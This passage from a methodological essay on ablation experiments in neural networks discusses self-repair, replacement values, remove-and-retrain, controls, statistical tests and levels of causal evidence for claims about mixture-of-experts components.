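where $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With an original logit of 15, a head that added 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A 2% reduction in size has made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this only a rough guide. In one head they examined, on the tokens where it mattered most, the size fell in 100% of cases with zero, 98.75% with the mean and 90.66% with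 another input's value. They therefore advise against zero, or suggest keeping the normalisation fixed during the experiment.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other before anything is removed, in five of seven families of language models. The vectors these layers add have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the removed output, mostly in the early layers.

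Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That was the first component's net effect before the ablation, although the small drop can look like self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from this kind of opposition, which is already present in the intact model.

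Heads that normally suppress copied words, together with the final normalisation, probably don't account for all of the repair that follows ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, and these two sources accounted for 0.46 of it. The other 0.51 came from the remaining heads and feedforward layers, which contributed more to the answer than before.

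The total effect is the right measure for an engineer deciding whether to delete an expert, because the deployed model will compensate in the same way. But a small total effect doesn't show that the expert contributed nothing in the intact model. The direct effect is also incomplete because, as *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) points out, it leaves out what a component does by changing the input to later layers. These experiments concern attention heads and whole layers, and Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether mixture-of-experts models have the same corrections between layers.

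### Removal and retraining

If a trained network fails when it receives unfamiliar values, the failure may have little to do with the information it lost. Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem for input features in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), tests whether a ranking of features by importance is any good:

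1. Rank the features of each input by estimated importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with an uninformative value in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new network on the changed data and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat the training five times, and repeat the whole procedure for larger shares of the features.

The retrained network has seen the replacement value throughout training, so a loss of accuracy is much more likely to come from missing information. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with a deliberately bad ranking that put the useful features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which would have made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the removals reached the useful ones.

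If accuracy doesn't fall after retraining, the removed features may have been useless, or the remaining features may have supplied the same information. Hooker and colleagues note that with fully redundant features, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Retraining therefore doesn't solve the problem of the two identical components.

The same reasoning applies to experts and branches, and removal and retraining can give very different results. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) found that the two effects differed by about a factor of ten in some networks that label each position in a sequence. In these networks, normalisation computes statistics over the whole sequence, which lets information travel between distant positions. Removing a component also broke this shared route, so the measured effect of removal included the value of both the component and the route. With other kinds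 of normalisation, the two effects differed much less.

Retraining has a corresponding limit, because it produces a different network. Even if the new network does equally well without a component, the original may still depend on it, as the Mamba prostate networks depended on gates that similar networks did without.

### Effects on a few inputs

Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 patients, of whom ten have a rare disease, and it gets 950 right, including those ten. Without one of its experts, it misses all ten but gives the same answers for everyone else. Accuracy falls only from 95% to 94%, so an engineer might delete the expert to save memory and leave the hospital with a system that never detects the disease.

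Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If removing a component lowers the loss by 1 on 5% of inputs, raises it by 1 on another 5%, and leaves the rest unchanged, the average change is zero even though one prediction in ten has changed considerably. In the OLMoE experiment, removing seven experts barely affected most tokens but severely affected a few, so the average was a poor guide to the effect on either group.

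The median, the extremes and the share of inputs whose prediction changes are therefore worth reporting, along with results for any group that matters in practice. Rushing and Nanda, for instance, measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Choosing inputs this way is sound if the choice uses only the intact model. If the experimenter picks the inputs with the largest removal effects, some of those effects will be large by chance, so they need checking on new inputs.

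### Controls and uncertainty

A drop in performance after removing a chosen component means little unless we know how much a random removal lowers performance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads most important for school maths problems from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Performance on the problems fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were set to zero and by 36.3% when they were set to their mean. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, so the chosen heads clearly matter more than most. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, replacing the chosen units with the mean lowered performance by 7.88% and replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop would have occurred with almost any units.

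The random components should resemble the chosen ones in everything except the property under test. An expert should be compared with another expert in the same layer, and the router should select both for the same tokens, since removing an expert that isn't running has no effect. The size of the disturbance matters too. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares each ablation with random disturbances of the same size, because later layers may be sensitive to any change at a particular point in the network. If they are, the damage doesn't show that the component's output contained anything important.

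Chance affects ablation results through both the choice of inputs and the training run. Testing more inputs reduces the uncertainty about one trained network, but it doesn't show whether another training run would produce a network that relies on the same components. A claim about a network design therefore requires several training runs, while testing one network on many inputs can be enough for a claim about that network.

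The intact and the ablated network should process the same inputs, so that the comparison depends only on the inputs where their results differ. Keng and Sun compared two language models this way, using the exact McNemar test on 2,990 questions about medical terms. Only the first model was right on 368 questions, and only the second on 197. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the models were equally good ($p < 0.001$).

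The same test works for ablation. Suppose removing a component lowers accuracy by two percentage points on 1,000 inputs. If 30 answers become wrong and 10 become right, the p-value is about 0.002. If 210 become wrong and 190 become right, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the p-value is about 0.34. In the second case, the component changes many predictions, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy.

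A non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small, though it is often taken as proof that a component does nothing. To show that an effect is negligible, the experimenter has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. In the audit by Engmann and colleagues, each test used 200 positions, so an estimated effect of 0.03 has an interval from about −0.11 to 0.17. If effects above 0.1 matter, this interval includes both negligible effects and effects that matter. With 1,000 positions, the same estimate would have an interval from about −0.03 to 0.09, which would be good evidence that the effect is too small to matter.

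Engmann and colleagues answered the concern about sample size by pointing to the one significant result in their control, but that result shows only that the experiment could detect an effect that large.

Khan and colleagues came closer to demonstrating a negligible effect, because removing the spectrogram branch changed the AUC by far less than their limit. They set that limit only afterwards, but for their main dataset they had written down in advance the ranges they expected for 28 results, and had listed five outcomes that would count against their claims. All but one of the results fell within the expected ranges, and none of the five outcomes occurred. Their other criterion, that the change be smaller than the standard deviation between runs, is weaker than it sounds, because noisier training makes it easier to meet.

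### Levels of causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many mistaken claims about networks come from using one kind of evidence to answer a different kind of question. They use three levels from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to an expert, these are:

1. **Association:** does the expert have a large gate weight when the network is right?
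2. **Intervention:** does removing the expert lower accuracy over a set of inputs?
3. **Counterfactual:** would the network have answered this particular question differently without the expert?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. An association may arise only because the gate favours an expert on easy questions, as with Chernov's accuracy figures. Engmann and colleagues describe the usual way of ranking experts for pruning as a step from the first level to the second, because it uses average routing statistics to predict what happens when an expert is removed.

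Joshi and colleagues also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. Either of the two identical components is sufficient for perfect accuracy, so neither is necessary. An experiment that restores one component's output and recovers the right answer therefore doesn't show that the network needs that component.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. They judged how much each claim asserted partly by its verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some researchers use these verbs loosely, so the study is better evidence of unclear wording than of false results.

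Some researchers consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify, but the difficulty is greater for claims about human concepts such as honesty than for claims about a single expert. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know every computation in a network and can repeat it exactly. To find out whether an expert changed one answer, an engineer can run the network on the same question twice, with and without the expert, but must still decide what counts as removing it.

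A serious objection is that ablation results, like gate weights, are questionable measures of contribution. They depend on the replacement value, whether the gate redistributes the missing weight to other components, whether later layers can respond, and which inputs and score are used, all of which the experimenter chooses. Li and Janson's results show that the choice of replacement value alone can change the measured loss ninefold. A critic could reasonably say that there is no single effect of removing a component.

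Ablation results depend on choices about how to remove a component, but the practical question often settles those choices. If an engineer plans to delete an expert and let the router pick the next one, the experiment should do the same. Otherwise, the experimenter can state the choices and test several. A conclusion that holds for all of them is fairly safe, but the experimenter should say so if it holds for only one. Gate weights also depend on arbitrary features of a network, such as the scale of its components, and no one can test whether those features affect the conclusion by looking at the weights alone.

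Another objection is that a measure doesn't need a causal interpretation if it works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. By this standard, an engineer may keep pruning by selection frequency as long as the pruned models perform well. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee success on another, and that causal evidence helps predict when a method will fail. Both points seem right to me for pruning, since good test results justify using the pruned model on similar text but don't justify claiming that the deleted experts did nothing.

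### The least evidence for five common claims

In the table, A is one component of a gated network.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The gate prefers A | A's gate weights on a stated set of inputs, with their average and spread | A's accuracy when used alone |
| A changes this prediction | The same input run with and without A, with the replacement value stated | A's gate weight, or an average removal effect |
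| Every component is used | A removal effect for each component that exceeds a limit set in advance and the variation due to chance, with joint removals where single ones show nothing | Near-uniform weights, high entropy or good overall accuracy |
| A is needed for the task | Worse results from networks trained without A, over several training runs and with a fair chance to adapt | A loss of accuracy when A is removed from one trained network |
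| The gate adapts to the input | Gate weights that vary between inputs, plus worse predictions when their training-set means replace them if the claim is that the variation helps | Average weights, or better results than a network without a gate |
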